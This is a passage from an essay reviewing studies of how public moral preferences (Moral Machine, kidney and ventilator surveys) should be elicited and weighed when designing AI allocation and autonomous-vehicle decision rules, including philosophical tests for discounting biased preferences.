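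*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examined whether people were changing their minds or just answering inconsistently. It analysed 404 people who had each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons between patients who differed in up to eight features. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced.

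The researchers split participants at the median on how consistently they answered repeated questions and on how well their models from successive sessions agreed. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changing how much each counted. Another 49 answered consistently although their models shifted, and 55 showed the opposite pattern.

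Relying on fewer features could mean that people had worked out what they cared about, in which case a designer should trust their later answers. It could also mean that they were tired, in which case the earlier answers would be the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and that they also need people's reasons.

Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time in three of four tests. This problem would directly affect an AI adviser modelled on a single surgeon.

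Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Among those who answered most consistently, these ratings differed more from the weights inferred from their choices than they did among other participants, probably because the consistent participants relied on very few features but reported more of them as relevant. The difference was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead. Still, it is a reason not to treat consistent answers as proof that people follow the principles they describe.

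Weights for a whole population should be less affected by wavering. If people waver at random, their changes largely cancel out, and the percentages move towards 50% without crossing it. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether the pooled answers stayed the same, but random wavering would have little effect on a program that uses only the ranking.

### Letting people decline to choose

A bigger worry is that some people do not want to choose at all. McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and let one group flip a coin instead of choosing. For each question, they counted the votes for each patient.

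| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| 62 people who could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

When people had to choose between two patients, the more popular one got 83% of the votes. When they could flip a coin instead, 62% chose the more popular patient and 30% chose the coin flip. Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when two options seem about equally good. If that were true, those who would have flipped a coin would split evenly when they had to choose, and the more popular patient would get 62% plus half of 30%, or 77%. The difference between 77% and 83% was too large to put down to chance. Ignoring the coin flips doesn't predict the result either, because the more popular patient won 89% of the remaining votes.

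If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they couldn't. This is the same kind of lean as in the imagined example of the director and the cleaner. But here the patients differed in age, drinking and dependents, which many people think should count, so the lean isn't necessarily a prejudice.

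People can also choose a coin flip for different reasons. In a second study, with 132 people in each group and 40 comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations on the 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. The explanation that people flip when the patients seem nearly equal gave the best predictions for 29 of them. The explanation that they flip when both patients have a strong claim did best for 22, and, surprisingly, the explanation that they flip when the patients are far apart did best for 11. A general-purpose neural network, which offers no explanation, did best for 30. These counts are rough because only 20 answers were available to fit each person's model, but no single explanation covers everyone. Somebody who flips because both patients have a strong claim may want a lottery even if one of them would score higher.

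### What a single comparison leaves out

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that forced choices hide conflicts within a single person. They went back to the 20 interviews about kidney allocation and looked for hedging, self-correction, reluctance and similar signs of indecision. Eighteen participants showed at least one such sign, and eight did so on two or more of the three comparisons they discussed. This is a generous measure, and Keswani and colleagues had counted only six people who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent who would gain ten years and a patient without dependents who would gain 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced-choice survey would record that participant's choice the same way as a confident one.

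Even when people answer without hesitation, a single pairwise comparison also cannot express a principle that concerns a whole set of decisions. Suppose two kidneys become available and each can go to a patient from group A or group B. Somebody who wants each group to get one kidney cannot say who should receive the first without knowing where the second will go. Asked about each kidney separately, this person has as much reason to answer A as B, so a model fitted to the answers would show no preference. Flanigan and Si prove that when a principle is balanced in this way, no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal how much weight a person gives it.

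The result can be worse if the balance is slightly uneven. A person who wants group A to get just over half of the kidneys may lean towards A in both comparisons. A model that treats the answers as independent would then give both kidneys to A, which is close to the worst outcome by that person's standard. Equal treatment raises the same difficulty. The principle that two cases differing only in race should have the same outcome applies to both decisions together, so a person cannot express it by answering either question alone. Researchers have to ask people about such principles directly.

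Flanigan and Si used simulated respondents to estimate how much harm forced answers do. When these respondents could not decide, they chose at random, followed the feature that mattered most to them or favoured the patient most like themselves. The recovered weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, decisions based on these weights lost at most 2.6% of what was at stake compared with the best available decisions. In the worst single case, the loss was between 17% and 39%, and it was highest when respondents favoured patients like themselves.

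Allowing the simulated people to report indecision made their weights much easier to learn. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the model assumes. These gains depend on people reporting indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real participants might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

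## When people's choices contradict what they say should matter

Surveys about kidneys and ventilators have seldom asked the public both to choose between people who differ in a feature and to say whether that feature should matter. Researchers who study self-driving cars have asked both questions on a large scale, and they disagree about what it means when the answers conflict. A car whose brakes fail may have to hit one person or another, and its makers have to decide beforehand how it will respond. As when two patients need the same ventilator, somebody dies either way, and the dispute is over which facts about the people should be allowed to influence the outcome.

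### The Moral Machine experiment

In June 2016 researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website designed as a kind of game. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported nearly 40 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

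Each session had 13 crashes. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six features twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, the number of lives at stake, and whether the characters were people or pets. The program also varied three circumstances at random: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. To test sex, it matched every woman with a man of the same kind, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. To analyse social status, Awad and colleagues compared only homeless people with executives.

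They used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival. Young characters' chance was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', so visitors spared the younger side in about 75 crashes out of 100. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the other estimates as 35 points for high over low status, 16 for fit over unfit people and 12 for women over men, or splits of about 68 to 32, 58 to 42 and 56 to 44. The split on status is slightly wider than the invented 64 to 36 split between the company director and the cleaner.

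Awad and colleagues compared their results with rules that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017. The commission wanted to prohibit any distinction based on personal features, including age, which clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young in their results. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they did not conclude that governments should do what the public prefers. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving nevertheless bars a car's system from weighing people by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering human life.

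The visitors were volunteers who had found a popular website, so they do not represent the population of any country. But the dispute that followed was about whether the game let visitors express what they wanted.

### Offering people equal treatment

Every crash was a forced choice, so a visitor who thought that cars should ignore sex could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom, aiming for samples that resembled each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed answers from the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They asked about one feature at a time, and about general policy rather than a particular crash. For example, they asked whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children, or kill children to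 save elderly people.

A randomly chosen 1,129 participants had only those two options. The other 1,223 could also say that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to mention killing too. In this version, the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for instance, whether the person was a man or a woman. The table shows three of the questions.

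| Feature | Two options only | "Treat equally" offered | Reworded third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 87.7% save women | 97.9% treat equally | 92.6% ignore sex |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% treat equally, 22.2% save children | 61.1% ignore age, 38.8% save the young |
| Number of people | 99.6% save more | 39.7% treat equally, 60.0% save more | 17.9% ignore number, 81.6% save more |

Nearly nine in ten people chose to save women when they had to favour one sex, but almost nobody wanted to favour either sex when they didn't have to. With the reworded option, large majorities also wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

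In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on who the people were, including their age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is good evidence against building the whole set of Moral Machine preferences into a car, but weak evidence about any one of them. Neither car matched the views of people who wanted cars to spare children but ignore sex and status, and most of them would probably have rejected the second car.

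Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the game had forced visitors to choose between Black and white people, their combined decisions might have revealed a racial bias. Nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars, and Bigman and Gray think the same caution should apply to choices based on sex, age and status.

### The reply and the sliders

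The Moral Machine team objected to the wording of the first study's third option in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), published in the same issue of the journal. The other two options described the car killing somebody, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The team pointed out that the same policy could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The milder rewording in the second study had already cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

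The objection has merit, but more for some features than for others. After the rewording, support for ignoring age fell by 16 points and support for ignoring numbers fell by 22. Support for ignoring sex fell by only five points and stayed above 90%. The two studies also used different groups of people, so the wording may not explain all of each drop.

Awad and colleagues also denied that the game had forced anybody to use age. The two sides of every crash differed in at least two ways, so a visitor who thought that cars should ignore age could decide by something else, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. The figures on sex suggest that many people did set that feature aside. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women in only about 56 crashes out of 100, whereas 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's participants favoured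 women when they had only sex to go by. But the defence assumes that people who want to ignore a feature can do so, and somebody who favours executives without noticing it cannot decide to stop.

The reply also contained new data. After 13 crashes, the website asked visitors whether they would help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle favoured neither. More than 99% of the people who saw this page moved at least one slider, which gave Awad and colleagues the final positions for 585,531 users.

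The sliders matched the choices on age, saving people over pets, saving more lives and saving pedestrians who cross legally, and most users did not settle on the middle for any of these. The middle was the most common position for sex and fitness, which had carried little weight in the crashes. Social status was the only feature on which the two measures clearly differed. Users had spared executives over homeless people in the crashes, but they treated high and low status alike on the slider. Awad and colleagues think the choices may well show an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

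Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the crashes the user had just judged. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier choices. Such reluctance would keep the sliders close to those choices, which weakens the evidence that people stand by their preference for the young. It would strengthen the evidence about status, because users moved that slider away from the estimate despite any wish to be consistent.

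Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it (between 190,862 and 581,496, depending on the feature) and again found a clear gap only on status. That check leaves out anyone who was content with the starting position. These users had also volunteered both to play the game and to explain their decisions, so they may have been unusually thoughtful or unusually keen to appear thoughtful.

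It is also unclear how users understood the sliders. According to the reply, users could express how important each feature *should* be, but the 2018 paper describes the same sliders as a record of how important users believed each feature *had been* in their decisions. A user who understood them the second way and put status in the middle was reporting that they hadn't gone by status, not that cars should ignore it. If they had in fact favoured executives, that report was mistaken. Bigman and Gray's second study provides some evidence that people think cars should ignore status, since 84.7% of its participants said so, but they were different people and had judged no crashes.

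### Impartiality and decision rules

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "equality" is the wrong name for what people want, because it could mean several things. They prefer *impartiality*, in a sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with regard to some feature if that feature has no influence on it. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, impartiality with regard to gender rules out choosing by gender, but the car still needs a rule for deciding which of them to hit.

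Suppose the car is heading for a woman and could swerve and hit a man instead. A lottery would give both the same chance of survival, while a rule that the car always stays on course would give the woman none. Both rules are impartial because neither takes sex into account. Other impartial rules would have the car alternate between staying and swerving, or always swerve to the right.

Rules can also be combined. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves. Swerving one way would save the mother, and swerving the other way would save the child. A rule of never swerving would kill both, and a lottery among all three options would still kill both a third of the time. The sensible rule is to rule out going straight, because it wastes a life, and then draw lots between the two swerves.

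To find out which rules people like, the researchers asked 102 participants how cars should be programmed to choose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each participant answered three questions about each pair. The first two options were always to run over one person or the other. The third varied by question and was to hold a lottery, alternate between the two, or leave the car on its course.

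Overall, participants took the impartial option in 68% of the questions. They took it in 76% of the questions where it was inaction, 67% where it was a lottery and 61% where it was alternation. The rates for the lottery and alternation were both statistically significantly lower than the rate for inaction. Choices varied even more by patient feature than by impartial rule. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of the questions about sex and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age, where the majority wanted to save the child.

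Each question in this study offered either inaction or a lottery as the alternative to favouring somebody, so nobody compared the two directly. More people gave up favouring somebody when the alternative was inaction than when it was a lottery. Paulo and colleagues find this understandable because inaction doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports related research in which people generally preferred a car to stay in its lane and accepted this as a default even when it did not minimise the expected harm.

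Some people also choose a lottery even when one option clearly does less harm. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021), students earned about €8.70 on average for a tedious task. Some of them then had to choose whether one other student or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer pick between these outcomes at random. When the losses were imaginary, 35% of 52 deciders chose the random draw, compared with 46% of 50 when the losses were real. The groups are too small to show that real losses caused the difference.

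The deciders knew they would learn who had lost, so they could not use the draw to avoid finding out. When 72 other students rated the decisions, half gave the most moral credit to the person who had left the choice to chance. Similarly, in *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, respondents saw random decisions as the most just, though slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

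These findings affect how to read the surveys about patients by McElfresh and colleagues and by Wilkinson and colleagues, which let people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People who didn't flip didn't necessarily want the difference between the patients to count. Some may have wanted it ignored but disliked using a coin flip to decide who lives. They might have accepted deciding by waiting time, but neither survey offered that option.

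Doing nothing with a donated kidney would let it spoil, so the nearest equivalent to inaction is to follow the existing waiting list. For ventilators, the equivalent would be to leave the machine with the patient already using it. But these defaults are impartial only if the disputed feature did not help create them. If wealthy people get onto waiting lists earlier, as Persad and colleagues complain, a program that follows the list will favour them even if wealth is not one of its inputs.

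### Explaining the gap

The lack of an equal-treatment option clearly explains part of the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why people who had to choose between men and women mostly saved women. If nothing else had influenced them, those who wanted equal treatment would have split about evenly. Among people who were offered equal treatment, only 2.1% chose to favour men or women. If the people who weren't offered it were otherwise alike, at least 87% of those who would have chosen equal treatment must have saved women when that option was missing.

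When people's choices favour a feature they say should not matter, the cause need not be bias. A person can believe that self-driving cars should ignore sex when deciding whom to save, but that if the cars must favour one sex, it should be women. These views are consistent because favouring women is only the person's second choice. Researchers could identify such second choices by asking people to rank three policies: ignoring sex, saving women first and saving men first. Anyone who openly ranks them in that order is prepared to defend favouring women as a second choice.

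People who disown a bias would reject the preference once they saw that it was theirs. The closest evidence of this is the movement of the status sliders. It would be stronger if the website had then shown users their decisions about executives and homeless people again and let them revise those decisions. Users who did so would have disowned their choices as well as the description of them. Whether a disowned preference deserves any weight depends on why one consults the public.

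Awad and colleagues also found that the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality. They suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences, which would fit the idea of an unnoticed bias. They also suggest that egalitarian norms may shape both a country's economy and its people's judgments, in which case some visitors may have favoured executives deliberately. A correlation between countries does not show which explanation is right.

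People may instead have used status as a proxy for other things. The Moral Machine's characters were small drawings, with no information about their health or families. A visitor could have assumed that the executive would live longer than the homeless person, or had children to support. Similarly, someone in the study by Paulo and colleagues might have saved the doctor for the sake of future patients, without caring about rank.

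Researchers can test this by stating the facts that people might be guessing at and checking whether the preference remains. Wilkinson and colleagues did this for age, and most people still gave the ventilator to the younger patient. None of these car studies did it for status. If the preference for executives disappeared once people knew that the characters were equally healthy and had the same number of dependents, their choices would be consistent with the principle that status itself should not count.

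The two sides also asked different questions. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do in one crash, while Bigman and Gray asked how all cars should be programmed. Someone might want a child to survive a particular crash and still object to a published rule that old people die first. The table groups the results on age by the kind of question and the options offered.

| Question | Two options only | Third option offered |
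|---|---|---|
| What should happen in this case? | About 75% of decisions spared the younger side (Awad and colleagues) | 71% to 79% chose the younger patient though they could toss a coin (Wilkinson and colleagues) |
| What should the general policy be? | 96% would save children (Bigman and Gray) | 22% would save children, or 39% would save the young after rewording (Bigman and Gray); about 59% when the third option was a definite rule (Paulo and colleagues) |

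When people had to pick a general policy, 96% favoured children, so asking a general question does not by itself make people impartial. Offering a third option does not always do so either, as the choices about ventilators show. Support for the young was weakest when people considered a general policy and could also ask for equal treatment without saying what would then happen. When Paulo and colleagues spelled out the alternative, support for the young rose again. The general question and the vagueness of "equally" therefore probably both matter, but the comparison mixes cars with ventilators and very different groups of participants. A study could separate the two effects by using one set of cases and randomly assigning people to the four cells of the table.

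Finally, people may say they favor equal treatment because they want to look fair. Awad and colleagues mention this as a weakness of asking about equality directly. It cannot be the only influence, because between a fifth and two-fifths of Bigman and Gray's participants openly said that cars should save the young at the expense of the old. People seem willing to state an unequal preference when they consider it respectable. The worry is more serious for status, because few people would consider a preference based on status respectable. Researchers could check this by varying how anonymous the answers are. If support for ignoring status dropped when answers were anonymous, that would suggest some people had expressed it to look fair.

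### Preferences that need an excuse

A wish to look fair can distort people's choices as well as their statements. In *A Model of Justification*, Ridout (2020) gives an economic account of people who act on a preference only when they can defend the result on other grounds. Her examples include an experiment on hiring for a traditionally male job. In one version the male candidate had more education and the female candidate had more experience, and in the other these advantages were swapped. Participants favoured the man in both versions. They denied that his sex had played a part and cited whichever he had more of, education or experience.

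In Ridout's model, a person has a true preference and a set of "respectable" preferences, which they believe a good and reasonable person might have. They first rule out any option that no respectable preference ranks first among the available options. From the rest, they choose the one they truly like best.

An invented example shows what this would do to a survey about kidneys. Suppose a participant privately wants company directors to come before cleaners, and otherwise cares more about time on the waiting list than about years of life gained. The participant accepts that reasonable people may disagree about which of those two matters more, but thinks that no reasonable person would count status. There are three patients:

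- Director 1 has waited five years and would gain ten years of life.
- Director 2 has waited two years and would gain 20.
- The cleaner has waited five years and one month and would gain ten.

Director 1 has waited less than the cleaner and would gain no more, so the participant has no excuse for choosing the director and chooses the cleaner. Between the two directors, either choice is respectable, so the participant follows their real view and picks director 1, who has waited longer. Either choice is also respectable between director 2 and the cleaner. The participant picks the director and explains that 20 years of life are worth more than 10, although they did not act on that argument when choosing between the two directors.

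The participant chooses the cleaner over director 1, director 1 over director 2, and director 2 over the cleaner, so the choices form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce this because it gives each patient one score, and scores cannot form a cycle. Fitted to many such answers, it would give moderate weights to status, waiting time and years gained. Those weights would not show that the participant favours directors only when they can cite another reason for the choice.

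The hiring experiment suggests how to detect this. Researchers could ask people to choose between a director and a cleaner and give their reasons. In half of the surveys, the director would have waited longer and the cleaner would gain more years from treatment. In the other half, these advantages would be swapped. If people mostly chose the director in both halves, and cited whichever advantage the director happened to have, neither advantage would explain their choices. Somebody who honestly weighed waiting time against years gained would sometimes switch to the cleaner when the advantages were swapped. The preference for the director should also shrink when the cleaner has a slight advantage on one measure and the two are equal on the rest.

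The model does not show whether people know they are using an excuse. Ridout allows that they may be justifying themselves to their own "better selves" as well as to onlookers, and a participant who sincerely believes the excuse would make the same choices as one who is hiding a preference. Anonymity might help to distinguish the two. Ridout notes that people may reveal their true preferences when nobody can trace a choice to them or when somebody else carries it out, and cites an experiment in which participants made blatantly selfish decisions through an agent. If participants favoured the director even without an excuse once their answers were anonymous, they had probably been worried about what others would think. If anonymity changed nothing, they may have been protecting their self-image, or may not have noticed the preference.

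## Following choices or deferring to stated principles

If the public says that social status should not matter but then favours a director over a cleaner, a designer has to go against one of these answers. Economists and political philosophers debated similar conflicts long before the public was surveyed about AI systems, and their arguments help designers decide which answer a system should follow.

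### The case for following choices

People can say that hospitals should both help the sickest patients and save as many years of life as possible without having to choose between these aims. But if a very sick patient would gain five years and a healthier one would gain 20, whoever chooses between the patients has to give up one of the aims. Awad and colleagues make this point in defence of the Moral Machine, which let them measure how much weight people give each moral priority relative to the others.

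Choices can also reveal exceptions that people would not think to mention when stating a principle. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that many people see having five children as a reason to give a parent the kidney, but that it might count for little if the parent had been convicted of child abuse. The principle that dependents should count doesn't settle this case, but enough choices between such patients would, provided that the statistical model lets one feature change the weight of another.

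There is also a democratic argument. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and that hospitals may lose support if they ignore those values. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, partly agree. They say a democratic government can legitimately pass a law that most people dislike, but while it is still deciding, public support for a policy is a reason in its favour.

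The argument that choices require a sacrifice is weaker for surveys, because respondents don't make the sacrifice themselves. Savulescu and colleagues report that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do. Some of the gap may arise because women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to take the test. Still, a choice between two imaginary kidney patients is more like the survey answer than the real decision. Awad and colleagues likewise call decisions in the Moral Machine "stated" preferences, because nobody could yet observe what people would do with real driverless cars.

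The democratic argument supports stated principles at least as well as choices. People who say that hospitals should ignore status know they are talking about a policy, but people who pick the director may not know that a statistician will turn their answer into a weight. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to this step from a single case to a rule, criticising the assumption that what one driver should do can be made the rule for every autonomous vehicle. A rule has effects that a single choice does not. If a program always put directors first, cleaners as a group would wait longer for kidneys and would know that their job was the reason.

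### The case for deferring to principles

People's choices aren't always a good guide to what they want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences, which appear in what people do and say, from *informed preferences*, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. If a man with pneumonia asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A, his informed preference is for A.

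Harsanyi treats drug addiction in a similar way. An addict may decide after careful thought to quit but keep giving in to the urge. If the addict shows a serious wish to stop, for example by seeking medical help, Harsanyi accepts stopping as the real preference. He was writing about people's own good, but the reasoning extends to their views about others. Someone who has thought about status and decided it should not matter, yet still tends to favour directors, has good reason to want a system that ignores status.

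Principles are also easier to defend to the people who lose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that people often deserve to know the reasons for moral decisions that affect their lives. A hospital can tell the cleaner that both patients had an equal claim and that the director won a lottery. It would struggle to justify choosing the director because members of the public tended to pick directors, when they also said that nobody should.

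Finally, people may object to a machine that acts on such a bias. Awad and colleagues expected objections from users who had favoured executives in the crashes but not on the sliders, though they did not report asking those users.

One objection to deference is that people may state principles only to look fair. Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have a fashionable preference and may eventually convince themselves that they have it. He calls such preferences *spurious* and refuses to count them, so his theory would not always support deferring to what people say.

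Principles can also be too vague to decide a case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say this of justice and autonomy, and add that a computer would need some way to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. Similarly, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue that referendum results are often too coarse to capture the reasoning behind the votes, although referendums appear legitimate because people vote directly. Asking the public whether a feature should count has the same drawback.

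A vague principle does less harm when the principle is to ignore a feature, because nobody has to decide how much weight to give that feature. Deferring to stated principles is therefore easiest for features that people reject, while their choices are most useful for features that they accept.

### Preferences that should not count

A designer who follows the public's choices has to add them up, and some may be prejudiced. Critics of utilitarianism, which judges policies by the total satisfaction they produce, have long raised this problem. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) recounts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams where most citizens find the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, a utilitarian might have to favour removing the minority.

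R. M. Hare, a defender of utilitarianism, replied that such cases are fantasies, because no real hatred is intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that the hatred need not be so intense if enough people share it.

Hare's defence is even less help to a designer who follows forced choices, because these don't record how strong a preference is. A very slight preference for the director counts as much as a strong one, and the model never weighs it against what the cleaner stands to lose.

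In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) distinguishes two ways to stop objectionable preferences from determining policy. An *output filter* lets every preference into the calculation but forbids certain results, as legal rights usually do. An *input filter* keeps objectionable preferences out of the calculation. Goodin favours input filters because he thinks a government disrespects people by counting a degrading preference, even if a right later blocks the result.

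Goodin wants, as far as possible, to justify this filtering, or laundering, by what people themselves want. For example, people who keep trying and failing to quit smoking have a preference about their own preferences, and a government that discourages smoking respects it. People may also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does too.

More controversially, Goodin would sometimes override a person's preference when it conflicts with another that the person holds only implicitly. He discusses a driver who understands the risks and still refuses to wear a seat belt, although the driver's other plans presumably depend on staying alive. Whoever launders the driver's preferences has to infer what the driver really wants, which leaves more room for error than with the smoker who states the preference outright.

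Harsanyi proposed a different test, based on malice. In a passage that Goodin quotes, he argues that we consider other people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't require us to help sadists cause suffering, however many sadists there are. This test excludes *antisocial preferences*, but it would probably affect few answers about kidneys, because someone can favour directors without wishing cleaners any harm.

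The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would discard much more. He separated personal preferences, which concern what people get for themselves, from *external preferences*, which concern what others should get. If a government counts external preferences, a person's share depends partly on how highly other people think of them, and Dworkin thought this denies people equal concern and respect. External preferences include both a racist's wish that Black patients go without treatment and a kind stranger's wish that parents be treated first.

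Most people who answer a survey about who should get a kidney are choosing for strangers, so applying Dworkin's test literally would exclude nearly all their choices, along with the public's principle that status should not count. But Dworkin was objecting to calculations of how well people's wishes are satisfied, and survey respondents may be judging what is just rather than expressing a wish. His argument still gives a reason not to lower a cleaner's chance of treatment merely because the majority thinks less of cleaners.

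John Rawls wanted ethics to start from *considered judgments*. According to Savulescu and colleagues' summary, the people who make these judgments must be impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake and seriously try to overcome their prejudices.

The table applies these tests to the hypothetical vote of 64 to 36 for the director. In that vote, an unnoticed bias changed nine votes, and ten people sincerely believed that status should count.

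| Test | What it discards | Resulting vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's test for malice | Preferences for other people's suffering | 64 to 36, unless some voters wish cleaners harm |
| Goodin's preferences about preferences | Preferences that people would rather not have | 55 to 45 |
| Rawls's considered judgments | Judgments made in ignorance or from prejudice | 55 to 45 if the ten keep their view on reflection, or an even split if they abandon it |
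| Dworkin's external preferences | Preferences about what others should get | No votes left to count |

The ten sincere votes are the hardest to deal with, because these voters have no principle of their own against counting status. Removing their influence requires appealing either to the majority's authority or to a moral argument that these voters are wrong.

### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

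Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose correcting people's judgments by experiment. They take the idea from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in 1976 that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they were better informed about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say research has confirmed this hypothesis, and they want to predict in a similar way how people would allocate kidneys under better conditions.

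Researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their choices changed. They would look for confusion by describing each patient with three, six or nine features. If someone gave a feature great weight only when there were nine, the extra detail might have confused them.

To reduce bias, researchers would hide the features that people say should be ignored. They would then check whether Black and white patients who were otherwise alike had the same chance of a kidney, and adjust the AI if they did not. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the result *artificial improved democracy* and acknowledge that they have not tested all of these methods.

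The proposal combines following people's choices with deferring to their stated principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that it does not impose outside standards, because most people already criticise others for judging out of ignorance or prejudice.

But people who agree that bias is bad may disagree about which judgments are biased, and whoever corrects them could bring in their own views, for example by choosing what information to provide. A researcher could tell participants that alcohol dependence runs in families, or that many heavy drinkers ignored their doctors' warnings. Both facts are relevant, but they would probably push people's choices in opposite directions.

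Confusion is also hard to identify. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that a person whose weights change when more features appear may be confused, or may sensibly think that one feature matters more when another is present. A researcher who dislikes the new weights might be too quick to call the person confused.

Showing participants the corrected answers would provide some protection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that new information improves a judgment, or at least brings it closer to a person's real values, when the person also considers the information relevant. Researchers could extend this to every correction by letting participants accept or reject the new answer. If most people rejected a correction, the researchers could no longer describe it as what the public would say without bias and would have to defend it as their own view.

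### Collective reflective equilibrium

Another approach is to use principles and choices to correct each other. In *reflective equilibrium*, a method that grew out of Rawls's work, a person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises whichever seems less sound until the two fit together.

Savulescu and colleagues adapted the method to public policy and called the result collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Researchers first survey the public and screen the answers, checking that people understood the question and had time to think, that the sample represents the population, and that the answers don't depend on wording or order. Where possible, citizens' juries or assemblies also discuss the issue. Policymakers, experts and members of the public then compare the remaining judgments with several ethical theories. They drop judgments that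 most reasonable theories reject, however popular, and put more trust in those that several theories support.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu describes a rescuer who can reach either a lifeboat with one person or a lifeboat with five. Of 109 members of the public, 107 chose to save the five and two to toss a coin. Utilitarians would save the five because more people would live. Contractualists, in Rawls's tradition, ask what people would choose if they did not know which of the six they were, and saving the five would give each of them a five-in-six chance of survival. Strict egalitarians would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Savulescu concludes that saving the larger number is the more plausible policy because the public and two major theories support it.

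Participants in the Moral Machine experiment tended to favor saving women. Savulescu and colleagues find that Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist arguments all count against using sex as a criterion, so under their method this preference should not influence policy.

Their screening, however, had not removed this preference. They judged the Moral Machine data robust partly because written and pictorial versions of the crashes produced the same results. But both versions forced people to choose, and when Bigman and Gray added equal treatment as an option, almost nobody wanted to favour either sex. Applying the theories removed the preference, but a better question would probably have done so earlier. Where theories disagree, applying them may not reveal such a mistake.

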